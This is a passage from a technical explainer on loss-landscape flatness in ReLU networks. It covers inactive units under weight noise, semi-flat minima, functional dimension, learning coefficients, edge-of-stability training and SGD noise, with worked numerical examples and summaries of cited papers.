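|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming weight, bias, outgoing weight | 2, 0, 1 | −1, −0.5, 3 | 0.5, −0.45, 2 |
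| Pre-activation | 2 | −1.5 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviations from zero | 14.1 | 10.6 | 0.35 |
| First-order variance of its contribution | 0.060 | 0 | 0.080 |
| True variance of its contribution | 0.060 | 0 (to many decimals) | 0.039 |
| Contribution without noise | 2 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Average contribution with noise | 2 | 0 (to many decimals) | 0.17 |

Unit 1's pre-activation is so far above zero that the unit behaves linearly, so the first-order formula is accurate. Unit 2 has the largest outgoing weight of the three but adds no noise, because its pre-activation would have to rise by more than ten standard deviations to switch it on.

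Unit 3 contributes only 0.10 to an output of 2.10 but accounts for more than half of the first-order variance. The first-order formula gives the unit a variance of 0.1² × (0.05² + 2² × 2) = 0.080. The true variance is only about 0.039, because noise switches the unit off in 36 per cent of draws, which limits how far its contribution can fall. This limit also raises the unit's average contribution from 0.10 to about 0.17. If the training target is 2.10, the first-order formula predicts that noise raises the squared loss by 0.070 on average, but the true rise is 0.052.

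If unit 3 starts just below zero, the first-order estimate of its variance is too low instead of too high. Changing its bias from −0.45 to −0.55, one standard deviation of the noise, moves the pre-activation to −0.05. The first-order variance falls from 0.080 to zero, but the true variance only falls from 0.039 to 0.017, and the unit's average contribution is 0.07 instead of zero. The Hessian is therefore completely different for two very similar units.

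### Switching in wide layers

How much this matters in a large network depends on how many units are near zero. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, bounds how far Gaussian weight noise moves the outputs and pre-activations of a deep ReLU network on one input. He analyses a version of the network in which every unit keeps its original on/off state, so disturbances pass through the layers linearly. His bounds use the network's actual activations and derivatives instead of the product of spectral norms that made the worst-case bound so loose. However, they apply to the original network only if no unit in the earlier layers has switched.

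This condition is hard to meet in a wide layer. The limit on the pre-activations contains a factor of √(2 ln(2DH/δ)), where D is the number of layers, H the number of units per layer and δ the allowed probability of failure. For ten layers of 1,000 units and δ = 0.01, this factor is 5.4, so to rule out switching, every pre-activation must be at least 5.4 noise standard deviations from zero. If the 1,000 pre-activations in a layer follow a standard normal distribution, the closest is typically about 0.001 from zero. The noise in the pre-activations would then need a standard deviation of roughly 0.0002 or less.

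The first-order formula can still be fairly accurate when some units switch. If the noise in these 1,000 pre-activations has a standard deviation of 0.1, about 32 units change state. For a typical unit, the formula's mean squared error in the output change is only about 4 per cent of the first-order value, because the units that switch had small outputs to begin with.

The shift in the average is a bigger concern because it is always upwards. If all 1,000 units have an outgoing weight of 1, their shifts add up to about 2.0, nearly as much as the random variation of 2.2. If the outgoing weights are randomly 1 or −1, most of the shifts cancel and the total is usually about 0.2. The Hessian is therefore least reliable where many units are near zero and affect the output in the same direction.

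### Adding inactive units to a fitted network

Permanently inactive units also explain why a wide ReLU network has many partly flat minima. In *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization*, Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2019) start with a network at a minimum of its training loss and build a wider one that gives the same outputs on the training data. They copy the original weights and add surplus units, choosing each one's incoming weights and bias so that its pre-activation is negative on every training input. Each surplus unit then outputs zero on those inputs, so its outgoing weights can have any values.

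A simple way to keep surplus units switched off is to scale the data so that no training input is longer than 1, then give each surplus unit incoming weights of zero and a bias of −2K, for some K above 1. As long as the incoming weights have a length of at most K and the bias stays between −3K and −K, the pre-activation is at most K − K = 0, so the unit outputs zero. We can make the flat region as large as we like by increasing K.

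Fukumizu and colleagues prove that if the narrow network is at a minimum, the wider one is too. Near this point, the training loss does not depend on the surplus parameters, and it depends on the copied parameters exactly as it did in the narrow network, so no small change can lower it. They call such a minimum semi-flat because it is exactly flat in the surplus directions but keeps its original curvature in the others. The construction works in any hidden layer, so a large network has many such minima.

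Another way to widen a network is to copy a unit and divide its outgoing weights among the copies. In a ReLU network, this often turns a minimum into a saddle point, from which some small changes lower the loss. The theorem behind this result assumes that no training input puts the copied unit exactly at zero. It also requires a certain matrix to be non-zero. This matrix is the sum, over the inputs that activate the unit, of the loss's gradient with respect to the outputs times the input. In a network with a single output, the matrix is zero at any minimum where the unit has a non-zero outgoing weight, so the theorem needs several outputs. *Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks* (2024) proves that a copy with an outgoing weight of zero can also become an "escape neuron", a unit through which training can leave the point. A unit that contributes nothing because its outgoing weight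 is zero is therefore much less stable than an inactive one.

### ReLU compared with smooth units

Surplus units with a smooth activation function lack this stability. A tanh unit with incoming weights and bias of zero outputs zero on every input, so changing its outgoing weight has no effect, but any change to its incoming weights switches it on. If the narrow network still makes training errors, the loss generally has a nonzero slope at the wider network's weights. If the training error is zero, the wider network is at a minimum, since the loss cannot go lower, but the loss generally curves upwards along the surplus units' incoming weights. In a ReLU network, the loss has zero curvature in all these directions. In this sense, Fukumizu and colleagues find that ReLU networks have flatter minima than smooth networks with the same number of surplus units.

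If a surplus tanh unit's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those weights are zero at a perfect fit, as they are for an inactive ReLU unit. The flatness extends further for the ReLU unit, because its weights can change together within a whole region without altering the output, whereas changing the tanh unit's incoming and outgoing weights together does alter it.

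Fukumizu and colleagues argue that the flatter ReLU minima should also generalise better. They use a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the error on new data to the training error plus a penalty. The penalty grows with the difference between a prior, which is a distribution over weights chosen before training, and a distribution centred on the trained weights. With the distributions they choose, every surplus incoming weight that must be specified precisely adds to the smooth network's penalty, while the ReLU network's surplus weights add nothing. But their prior for the ReLU network already confines the surplus units to the inactive region, while their prior for the smooth network is very broad. A narrow prior around zero for the surplus tanh weights would remove most of the extra penalty. The bound is valid, but ReLU's advantage under it comes largely from the choice of priors.

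Their experiment has a similar limitation, because it does not test whether training finds better functions at flat minima. They generated ten training points from a network with one hidden unit, added noise to the targets, and fitted them almost exactly with five ReLU or tanh units. They then added inactive surplus units and perturbed all the weights with 1,000 random draws of Gaussian noise. As the number of surplus units grew, the error on new data rose in the tanh networks but not in the ReLU networks. Fukumizu and colleagues attribute this to the sharp directions that surplus tanh units create. Without the weight noise, however, the wide tanh network computes exactly the same function as the narrow one, so its test error is the same. The experiment therefore shows only that surplus tanh units make the outputs less stable under weight noise.

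### New inputs

This flatness is in the loss on the training inputs, and a unit that is inactive on all of them may switch on for a new one, as Fukumizu and colleagues point out. Suppose the training inputs are numbers between −1 and 1, and a unit has an incoming weight of 1, a bias of −2 and an outgoing weight of 100. Its pre-activation on the training inputs is at most −1. With noise of 0.1 on each parameter, the chance that it switches on for a given training input is less than one in a trillion, and the training loss would be just as flat if the outgoing weight were a million. At a new input of 3, the unit's pre-activation is 1, so it adds 100 to the output, and the same noise gives this contribution a standard deviation of about 32.

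A first-layer unit that is off on every training input can switch on only outside the range of the training data. Its pre-activation is a linear function of the input plus a constant, so if it is negative on all training inputs, it is also negative on every weighted average of them. With one-dimensional data, these averages cover everything between the smallest and largest training inputs. With hundreds of dimensions, there is usually no such guarantee for a new input, because it is rarely a weighted average of the training inputs. In the construction of Fukumizu and colleagues, the surplus units stay off on every input of length at most 1, so the stability extends to new inputs within that limit.

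A classical bound from statistical learning theory limits how often a first-layer unit that is inactive on every training example can be active on new data from the same source. The inputs that activate the unit lie on one side of a flat boundary, and the bound holds for all such boundaries at once, including those learned from the training data. With 10 input dimensions and 10,000 training examples, it guarantees with 95 per cent confidence that the unit is active on at most about 3 per cent of new inputs. With 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, the limit is about 80 per cent, which is too weak to be useful. Even when the limit is low, it does not restrict how much the unit changes the output when active.

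## Counting the weight changes that leave the training outputs alone

Each weight of a permanently inactive unit can change slightly on its own without changing the training outputs. Other weights can do so only in combination, as when we rescale an active unit. Vivek Hebbar's LessWrong post *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* (2022) proposed a way to count all the directions in weight space that leave the training outputs unchanged, and a reason why some solutions have more than others.

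### The output-gradient matrix

The matrix G has a row for each of the p weights and a column for each of the n training inputs, where column gᵢ is the gradient of output i with respect to the weights. To first order, a weight change δ moves output i by gᵢ · δ, so it leaves all the training outputs unchanged if it is perpendicular to every column. If G has rank r, its columns span r dimensions, which leaves p − r independent directions with no first-order effect.

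At a perfect fit under squared loss, the loss has zero curvature in exactly these directions. The Hessian is then GGᵀ/n, which gives

δᵀHδ = (1/n) Σᵢ (gᵢ · δ)²

This is zero only if every gᵢ · δ is zero, so the Hessian has the same rank as G.

Hebbar also considers the whole set of weights that give the same training outputs. Each training input adds one constraint, which normally removes at most one dimension, so the set has at least p − n dimensions except at unusual points. Where the set is smooth, moving along it changes no output, so every gᵢ is perpendicular to it and it has at most p − r dimensions. In the earlier network with 1,201 weights, 200 training examples leave at least 1,001 dimensions. The set can have more only if some of the 200 output gradients are linear combinations of the others.

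### Inputs that share their activations

Hebbar attributes such dependence to networks losing information. If a layer has identical activations for two different inputs, the network does the same calculation for both from there on, so their output gradients have the same entries for all later weights and can differ only in those for earlier weights.

If m inputs share their activations at a layer, their gradients can differ only in the entries for the p₀ weights before that layer, so the m gradients have rank at most p₀ + 1. With 50 such inputs and 30 earlier weights, at least 19 of the gradients are linear combinations of the others.

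ReLU often removes part of the earlier entries too, since a unit that is off has zero derivatives. The smallest case has two inputs on which every hidden unit is off. The output on both is the output bias c, so both gradients are 1 for c and 0 for every other weight, and G has rank 1 instead of 2.

A network with one input and one hidden unit has four weights, w, b, v and c. If w = 1, b = −2 and v = 1, the unit is off at the inputs 0 and 1, and we can vary w, b and v slightly without changing either output. If b = 1 instead, the unit is on at both inputs, and the gradients of the outputs with respect to (w, b, v, c) are (0, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2, 1). These gradients have rank 2, so only two free dimensions remain.

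Inputs with the same activations at a layer get the same output, so a network that fits the training data perfectly can give two examples the same activations only if their targets are equal. This makes the mechanism more plausible when there are only a few distinct targets, as in classification, than when the targets are noisy measurements and no two are exactly equal.

### Redundant data or lost information

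In the comments on Hebbar's post, one reader objected to the name "information loss", arguing that if five examples add no constraint, they are redundant and the network has lost nothing. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that the description seemed sketchy. The objection is fair for examples that are redundant in any network, such as exact duplicates. But redundancy can also depend on the weights. The inputs 0 and 1 above give two independent constraints when b = 1 and only one when b = −2.

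The mathematician Spencer Becker-Kahn objected that low rank need not mean that the network has lost information, even though lost information can cause low rank. Hebbar replied that by "indicates" he meant "strongly suggests", and asked for a plausible cause of low rank that involves no information loss.

An example in Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024), in *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, contains one. They take the same four-weight network on the inputs 0, 1 and 2. As long as v is not zero, the rank depends only on where the hidden unit is on:

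| Hidden unit is on at | Rank of G | Dimensions with the same outputs |
|---|---|---|
| no input | 1 | 3 |
| one input | 2 | 2 |
| two inputs | 3 | 1 |
| all three inputs | 2 | 2 |

When the unit is on at all three inputs, the rank is only 2, even though the unit's activation is different for each input (unless w = 0). The network is linear on these inputs, so raising b by a small amount t and lowering c by vt changes no output. The rank can therefore be low because the network computes a simple function of its inputs, even if its activations distinguish them all.

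Larger networks have the same kind of freedom. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) calls two ReLU units synchronised if they are on for exactly the same training inputs. We can mix the incoming weights of synchronised units and undo the mixing in their outgoing weights. Ordinary rescaling gives ten units ten free directions, but ten synchronised units can have up to a hundred. Each linear dependence between the activations in a layer also adds as many free directions as the next layer has units.

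Becker-Kahn also warned that "information loss" could become just another name for low rank. Hebbar avoids this problem by defining information loss in terms of identical activations, but that definition covers only some of the causes of low rank.

### Standard mathematics and the choice of loss

Becker-Kahn pointed out that the dimension count is a standard result, the submersion theorem, which holds for any smooth function and uses nothing specific to neural networks. Hebbar agreed and described the mathematics as groundwork for the claim about information loss. The count therefore cannot explain why neural networks generalise. Any explanation has to come from the layers, the activation function or the training method.

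Whether H and G have the same rank also depends on the loss. Becker-Kahn showed that for a general loss, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the outputs appears between the two copies of G. Hebbar replied that the ranks are still equal at a perfect fit if the loss is a sum of terms that each depend on a single output. Each term must also have positive curvature there. For example, if the loss is the fourth power of the error, the Hessian is zero at a perfect fit whatever the rank of G.

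Cross-entropy does not meet this condition if we use the raw class outputs, because adding the same number to all of them leaves the predicted probabilities and the loss unchanged. Hebbar suggested counting changes in the probabilities instead.

Bushnaq and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the training loss with a "behavioral loss", the mean squared difference between a network's outputs and those of the trained network. This loss is zero at the trained weights by definition, even if training stopped early, so its Hessian there has the same rank as G wherever the derivatives exist.

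### Functional dimension

*Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues, 2022) calls the rank of G on a finite set of inputs the batch functional dimension. The full functional dimension is the largest rank that any finite set of inputs can give, so it counts the independent ways small weight changes can alter the function anywhere.

Their example has one input, two hidden units and seven weights, with ReLU applied to the output as well. For some weights, the function is a line with two bends, described by five numbers: the positions of the bends, two slopes and a height. Its functional dimension is therefore 5, and the other two of the seven dimensions come from rescaling the two hidden units. For other weights, the function is zero up to a single bend and then rises in a straight line, so its functional dimension is 2. In this case, one hidden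 unit is active on part of the input range, but its outgoing weight is negative and the output ReLU removes its effect.

*On Functional Dimension and Persistent Pseudodimension* (Grigsby and Lindsey, 2024) proves that Hebbar's upper bound is usually exact. Near all settings of the weights except a set of zero volume, weight space splits into r dimensions that change the outputs on a given set of inputs and p − r that do not. In a network with more weights than examples, the settings that fit the training data perfectly usually have zero volume too, so the theorem does not guarantee that training avoids the exceptions.

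For networks with a single output, Grigsby and Lindsey also prove that, for almost all weights, the functional dimension is no greater than the persistent pseudodimension, their local measure of complexity. They conjecture that the two are equal. A bound on test error based on this measure is a goal for later work.

Random networks often have less than the maximum functional dimension, which is the number of weights minus one for each hidden unit. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, drew 5,000 random networks for each of several shapes, with inputs and hidden layers of equal width. The share that reached the maximum was:

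| Width | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

Inactive units are one reason for the shortfall. Another is that two units in consecutive layers may never be active on the same input, so the weight between them has no effect. Neither fully explains the results, because in several network shapes the functional dimensions clustered at values about one layer width apart. An inactive unit should lower the dimension by twice the width, and a pair that is never active together should lower it by only 1. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick suggest that low functional dimension should make the loss flatter and favour simpler functions that generalise better, but they did not test this.

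Bona-Pellissier and colleagues measured the rank during training on the MNIST handwritten digits and found that it typically fell. The largest rank that any inputs could give stayed close to the number of weights, so the networks could still respond to weight changes in many more ways on other kinds of input. Function-preserving rescaling can change the Hessian's eigenvalues but not the rank, which gives the rank one advantage as a measure of flatness. But the networks with a higher final training loss also had a lower rank, so a low rank may partly reflect a poorer fit.

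### Which solutions training finds

Hebbar tested whether training favours solutions with higher-dimensional sets of equivalent weights, which seem easier to hit because they are larger. In networks with about 20 weights and four training examples, dimension did not predict well which solution training reached. In a later update, he reported that networks with more surplus weights were less likely to reach a solution of reduced rank, yet their behaviour on new inputs became more consistent from run to run. He gives no figures, and the networks were tiny, but both results count against dimension as the main reason training finds solutions that generalise.

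*Broad Basins and Data Compression* (2022) reports a similar experimental result for XOR, a task with four examples in which the target is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A ReLU network with two hidden units has nine weights and can solve XOR with a rank of 4 or 3. The rank can be 3 if both units are off on the two examples with target 0 and each unit is on for a different one of the other two, which leaves 6 free dimensions instead of 5.

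For each network size, the experimenters trained 150 networks from different random weights and counted the Hessian eigenvalues close to zero. They call this number the Rashomon dimension, after their name for the set of all weights with zero training loss. They expected most runs to reach the highest possible dimension, but the most common value was slightly lower, and wider networks reached the maximum less often.

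One problem with the expectation is that a set's dimension does not determine how many starting points lead to it. With two weights x and y, the minima of the loss x² form a line, while the loss x² + y² has a single minimum. Gradient descent with small steps reaches a minimum from every starting point in both cases, so the region that leads to the line is no larger than the region that leads to the point. The post also suggests that solutions of slightly lower dimension may be more numerous because they have more equivalent versions in weight space. A commenter added that the slopes around a set of minima also matter, since a narrow hole with vertical sides is harder to fall into than a wide funnel that ends in a point.

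Hebbar later wrote that he no longer believed the exact claim was relevant to practical networks, although a version with nearly dependent gradients might be salvageable. Nearly dependent gradients produce small but nonzero eigenvalues, which add as much to the rank as large ones do.

McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq (2022), in *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*, take the size of the eigenvalues into account. Their example is the function θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂cos(x), whose output gradient has the entries 1, x and cos x, which they call features. Up to a constant, the entries of the Hessian are the sums of the products of the features over the training inputs. A zero eigenvalue means that some combination of features is zero on all of those inputs, and a small one means that it is nearly zero. If the training inputs are 0, 2π and 4π, then cos x is always 1, so raising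 θ₀ and lowering θ₂ by the same amount changes no training output, but it changes the output at x = π by twice that amount.

Becker-Kahn objected that this example is unusually simple because the function is linear in its weights, so its derivatives do not depend on them. He also asked whether a "feature" was anything more than an entry of the output gradient. Bushnaq replied that a feature is a unit's activation, or a linear combination of activations, as a function of the input. He accepted that treating the network as one large linear layer works only for very small weight changes. So the eigenvalues describe the minimum's immediate surroundings better than the rank does, but they do not describe what happens further away.

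### The learning coefficient

The Hessian can be misleading even very close to a minimum. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight x and then by a weight y, with no activation function. If the input is 1 and the target is 0, the squared loss is proportional to x²y². At x = y = 0, the output gradient is (y, x) = (0, 0), so G has rank 0 and both directions seem free. But the loss is zero only on the two axes, where x or y is zero, so moving diagonally away from the origin raises it.

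Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures how much room there is around a minimum by volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of the nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. Bushnaq and colleagues define the learning coefficient as

λ = limit of d ln V(ε) / d ln ε as ε approaches 0

If V is proportional to ε^a, then λ = a, so a small coefficient means that V shrinks slowly as the allowed loss falls.

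For the loss x² + y², the region with loss below ε is a disc of area πε. For the loss x²y², the region is where |xy| is below √ε, and its area within the square where x and y lie between −1 and 1 is 4√ε(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)).

| | x² + y² | x² | x²y² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area with loss below 0.01 | 0.031 | 0.40 | 1.32 |
| Area with loss below 0.0001 | 0.00031 | 0.040 | 0.22 |
| Hessian rank at x = y = 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
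| Learning coefficient λ | 1 | ½ | ½ |

When the loss is quadratic in r directions and constant in the others, λ is r/2, half the rank of the Hessian. This holds for x² + y² and for x², but not for x²y², where λ is 1/2 but the Hessian at the origin has rank zero. Bushnaq and colleagues call 2λ, calculated for their behavioural loss, the effective parameter count. By the same formula, x²y² has one effective parameter.

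A comment on *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* gives a simpler example, a single weight w with a loss of w²ᵏ. The coefficient is 1/(2k), which is ¼ for w⁴ and ⅙ for w⁶, although both have a second derivative of 0 at w = 0.

Because λ is a limit, it does not reflect how steep the loss is. The losses x² and 100x² have the same coefficient, although x can vary only a tenth as far under the second before reaching the same loss. λ also depends on terms that may be too small to matter. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of the loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. For losses well above c⁴, the w⁴ term dominates and the volume shrinks with exponent ¼. Well below c⁴, the exponent is ½, which is the value of λ. (The paper puts the change at c^(1/4), but the two terms are equal at w = c, where each is c⁴.) Bushnaq and colleagues propose measuring the exponent at a chosen loss instead of taking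 the limit, though they consider the choice of that loss an open problem. Another option is to estimate the volume itself, as some later correlational studies do.

The theory covers Bayesian learners with a lot of data. Such a learner starts by assigning some probability to every setting of the weights instead of choosing one. After n examples, it has multiplied each setting's initial probability by a factor proportional to e^(−nL), where L is the average loss per example. Only settings within about 1/n of the lowest loss keep much of their probability, so the total probability near a minimum is roughly proportional to V(1/n), or n^(−λ). With 10,000 examples and two equally good minima, one with λ = ½ ends up with about 100 times the probability of one with λ = 1, if we ignore constants and logarithms. The minimum with λ = ½ remains more probable even if its loss is slightly higher, as long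 as the difference is less than about 0.0005.

This calculation does not show that gradient descent, which is a different procedure, prefers minima with small coefficients. The comment on *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* grants that ordinary training is not Bayesian, but says that empirical and mathematical evidence still makes the Bayesian quantities relevant. It also says that the limiting behaviour already appears with about 200 examples. That cannot be true of every model, because for x²y² the exponent at a loss of 1/200 is still about 0.36, well below the limit of 0.5.

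## Training experiments on why some networks end up flatter

The number of free directions at a minimum poorly predicts which solutions training reaches. The learning rate η, which multiplies the slope of the loss in each training step, has a clearer influence. If it is large, gradient descent cannot settle at a sharp minimum.

### The learning-rate limit

Take a single weight θ with loss ½λθ², where λ is the curvature. The slope is λθ, so one step of gradient descent gives

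new θ = θ − ηλθ = (1 − ηλ)θ

Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the curvature. The distance shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires λ to be below 2/η. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. At a curvature of 5, each step halves the distance. At 15, each step also halves it, but the weight jumps to the other side of the minimum every time. At 25, the factor is −1.5, and after ten steps the weight is about 58 times as far away as it was at the start.

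With many weights, the same calculation applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, and gradient descent diverges if any eigenvalue exceeds the limit. Stability therefore depends on the largest eigenvalue, not the trace. In the earlier comparison of two Hessians, A had one eigenvalue of 100 and B had a hundred eigenvalues of 2. Gradient descent is stable at A only if η is below 0.02, but at B it is stable for any η below 1, even though B has twice the trace. Some theorems on test error start by assuming a minimum within this limit, called a stable minimum.

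### The edge of stability

Classical analyses assume that the curvature stays below 2/η throughout training. MacDonald and Vidal (2026) note in *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Near a Manifold* that deep networks frequently violate this condition. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) showed what happens when the condition fails. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes every step from all the training data, at various fixed learning rates.

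*Flatland* (Galli, Fox and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as two phases. At first the loss falls steadily while the largest eigenvalue rises, which Cohen and colleagues call progressive sharpening. The second phase, the edge of stability, begins when the eigenvalue reaches about 2/η. The eigenvalue then hovers there, while the loss goes up and down from step to step but still falls over longer periods. The learning rates that reached this phase very early gave the fastest training, and even larger ones usually made training diverge.

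Gradient descent moves towards sharper regions by itself, and the learning rate limits how sharp they get. If two networks both reach the edge of stability, the largest Hessian eigenvalue is about half as large in the one trained with twice the learning rate.

On a quadratic, exceeding the limit would be fatal, because the curvature is the same everywhere. In a network, the curvature changes as the weights move. Wang and Roberts (2024), in *Can Stability be Detrimental?*, illustrate this with two weights and the loss (θ₁θ₂)². Every point with θ₁ = 0 is a minimum, and its largest eigenvalue is 2θ₂². They start at θ₁ = −0.1 and θ₂ = 10, where the curvature is about 200, and try four learning rates. Iterating the updates gives these results:

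| Learning rate η | Limit 2/η | Curvature where training ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2,000 | 200 |
| 0.0095 | 211 | 200 |
| 0.011 | 182 | 161 |
| 0.013 | 154 | 83 |

With η = 0.013, θ₁ changes sign at every step and grows in size from 0.1 to 2.3 over eight steps, while the loss rises from 1 to about 356. The large θ₁ produces a large slope along θ₂, so θ₂ drops from 10 to 6.4. This brings the curvature under the limit, and θ₁ then shrinks to zero. The curvature ends well below the limit because θ₂ keeps falling until θ₁ is small again.

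Wang and Roberts emphasise that the steepest direction rotates in the process. In this run, it starts about 1 degree from the θ₁ axis, turns to about 26 degrees at the height of the instability and then turns back. They conjecture that such rotations let a network explore flatter regions.

The example is limited because all of its minima compute the same function, with θ₁θ₂ equal to zero. The instability therefore makes the solution flatter but cannot change its test error.

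### Experiments with unstable training

To look for the same behaviour in real networks, Wang and Roberts trained a ReLU network with four hidden layers of 32 units on 1,000 FashionMNIST images, again using full-batch gradient descent. During each instability, the steepest eigenvectors gradually rotated away from their earlier directions. When Wang and Roberts cut the learning rate to a fifth of its value before the instability had ended, the rotation reversed immediately.

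In another test, they set the learning rate to zero along the unstable directions only. The largest eigenvalue then rose as it does when the learning rate is small in every direction. This is good evidence that movement along those directions keeps the curvature down, because the learning rate in the other directions was unchanged.

The flattening from large steps also persisted after the learning rate fell. Wang and Roberts trained networks at a large learning rate, reduced it to 0.01 and let the curvature rise to its new maximum. This maximum was lower when the initial learning rate was larger or was used for longer.

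For test performance, they trained 235 FashionMNIST networks and 120 small VGG networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, with five random starts per learning rate. Average accuracy on held-out images hardly changed as long as the learning rate was below the stability limit. It improved sharply above the limit and fell again when the learning rate became extremely large. On larger training sets, held-out accuracy rose as follows:

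| Network and training set | Learning rate 0.1 | Learning rate 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19, 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | 67.09% | 73.56% |
| VGG19, 500,000 images made by cropping and flipping the originals | 78.12% | 84.07% |
| ResNet20, the same 500,000 images | 83.66% | 87.32% |

They did not compute the stability limit for these larger runs, so the table shows that large learning rates help but not how large they need to be.

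The learning rate changes many things besides flatness, and Wang and Roberts doubt that low curvature causes the better accuracy. They compared small VGG networks in groups of nine that shared a learning rate and differed only in their starting weights. The average rank correlation between the largest eigenvalue and generalisation was 0.56 at learning rates above the limit but −0.27 at extremely large ones. Because the correlation changes sign with the learning rate, it is weak evidence that low curvature causes better generalisation, although groups of nine are too small to settle the question. The networks also used cross-entropy loss, which has lower curvature when predictions are more confident, so differences in final curvature may partly reflect confidence.

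Wang and Roberts take a firmer position in a later paper, *Training Instabilities Induce Flatness Bias in Gradient Descent* (2025), stating that the move to flatter regions improves generalisation. The rotation of eigenvectors remains the central mechanism in their journal paper, *Training instabilities favor flatter solutions in gradient descent* (2026), according to the University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions*.

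### Gradient noise and label noise

Most training uses small random batches, that is, stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, build on earlier work in which SGD with a small learning rate approximately minimises

L(θ) + (η/4) × (mean squared length of the batch gradient)

Among solutions with equal training loss, SGD should therefore prefer those where the gradient varies least between batches.

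Label noise turns this into a preference for low curvature. Suppose the network has one output and fits the true targets exactly, but training adds fresh noise of variance τ² to the label at every step. With one example per batch and squared loss, the gradient is the noise times the output gradient gᵢ, apart from its sign. Its mean squared length is τ² times the mean of ‖gᵢ‖², and this mean is the trace of the Hessian. The extra term is then

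(η/4) τ² tr(H)

With B examples per batch, the noise partly averages out, which makes the term B times smaller. Large learning rates and small batches therefore strengthen the preference for a small trace. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) proves that such a preference exists. How batch size affects test error is a separate question.

Without label noise, the term disappears once the network fits the training data perfectly, because the gradient is then zero on every example. So ordinary batch noise can favour flat solutions only while the network still makes errors on it.

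Adding Gaussian noise to the weights during training also favours a small trace, because the trace determines how much such noise raises the loss on average. Variational learning trains a distribution over weights instead of a single setting, and *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (Ghosh, Cong and colleagues, 2025) reports that it reaches flatter solutions than gradient descent.

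With several outputs, gradient noise can favour sharper solutions. Noise in one label multiplies only that output's gradient, so SGD gives more weight to the noisier outputs, while the trace weights all outputs equally. A network without activation functions is enough to show the effect. It has one input with a mean square of 1, one hidden unit with incoming weight a, and two outputs with outgoing weights v₁ and v₂. The first target equals the input and the second is always zero, so a perfect fit needs v₁ = 1/a and v₂ = 0. The trace of the Hessian is then

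1/a² + 2a²

which is smallest, at 2.83, when a² is about 0.71. If the label noise has variances τ₁² and τ₂², SGD instead minimises a multiple of

τ₁²/a² + (τ₁² + τ₂²)a²

SGD finds the flattest solution when the noise in the two labels has equal variance. With variances of 1 and 99, it tends towards a² = 0.1, where the trace is 10.2. The noise in the second label reaches v₂ through a, so SGD reduces its effect on v₂ by shrinking a, and v₁ has to grow to preserve the fit.

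Xu and colleagues prove that, in deep linear networks, SGD reaches the flattest solution if the label noise is equal and independent across outputs, but can reach an arbitrarily sharp one if the noise is unequal enough. In their experiments, more unequal noise also led to sharper solutions in ReLU networks and transformers. Switching from SGD to full-batch gradient descent stopped the sharpening, which supports their claim that batch noise caused it.

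### Large steps and inactive units

Inactive units add nothing to the trace, so penalising the trace pushes down the pre-activations and outgoing weights of active units. This may make some pre-activations negative, which switches their units off.

*SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2023) connects large learning rates to this kind of sparsity. Its proof covers only diagonal two-layer networks, in which each input passes through its own pair of weights, according to *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2023). For general networks, the result is a conjecture.

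Galli and colleagues trained several architectures on 5,000 images each from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and EMNIST (handwritten characters). Before each step, their algorithm doubled or halved the learning rate to find roughly the largest one that kept the loss from rising too far above its recent values. With these large steps, training was at the edge of stability from the start.

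In many runs, the largest eigenvalue fell to exactly 2/K, where K is the number of classes. This is the lowest possible value for these networks, because their loss averages the squared errors over the K outputs, so the curvature along each output bias is always 2/K. Where the largest eigenvalue reached 2/K, more than 95 per cent of the units in at least one layer had outputs close to zero.

In the runs that reached this floor within about 100 steps, training accuracy stayed at chance and the hidden-layer gradients dropped to about 0.0001. These runs are real instances of the earlier example, in which large negative biases switch off every hidden unit and make the loss perfectly flat. Other runs stayed slightly above the floor and often reached low training loss and high test accuracy, although they too had a layer in which nearly all outputs were close to zero.

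At a learning rate of K, the edge of stability is exactly at the floor. When Galli and colleagues kept the learning rate below K, runs that had got stuck trained successfully at a slightly higher curvature. Extreme flatness evidently went with inactivity in these experiments, and the flattest networks were the worst.

### Sparse activations in ordinary transformers

Activation sparsity also appears when training isn't designed to produce it. Li and colleagues (2022) studied transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image. Some layers mix information between tokens. Others, called MLP blocks, apply a network with one hidden layer to each token separately.

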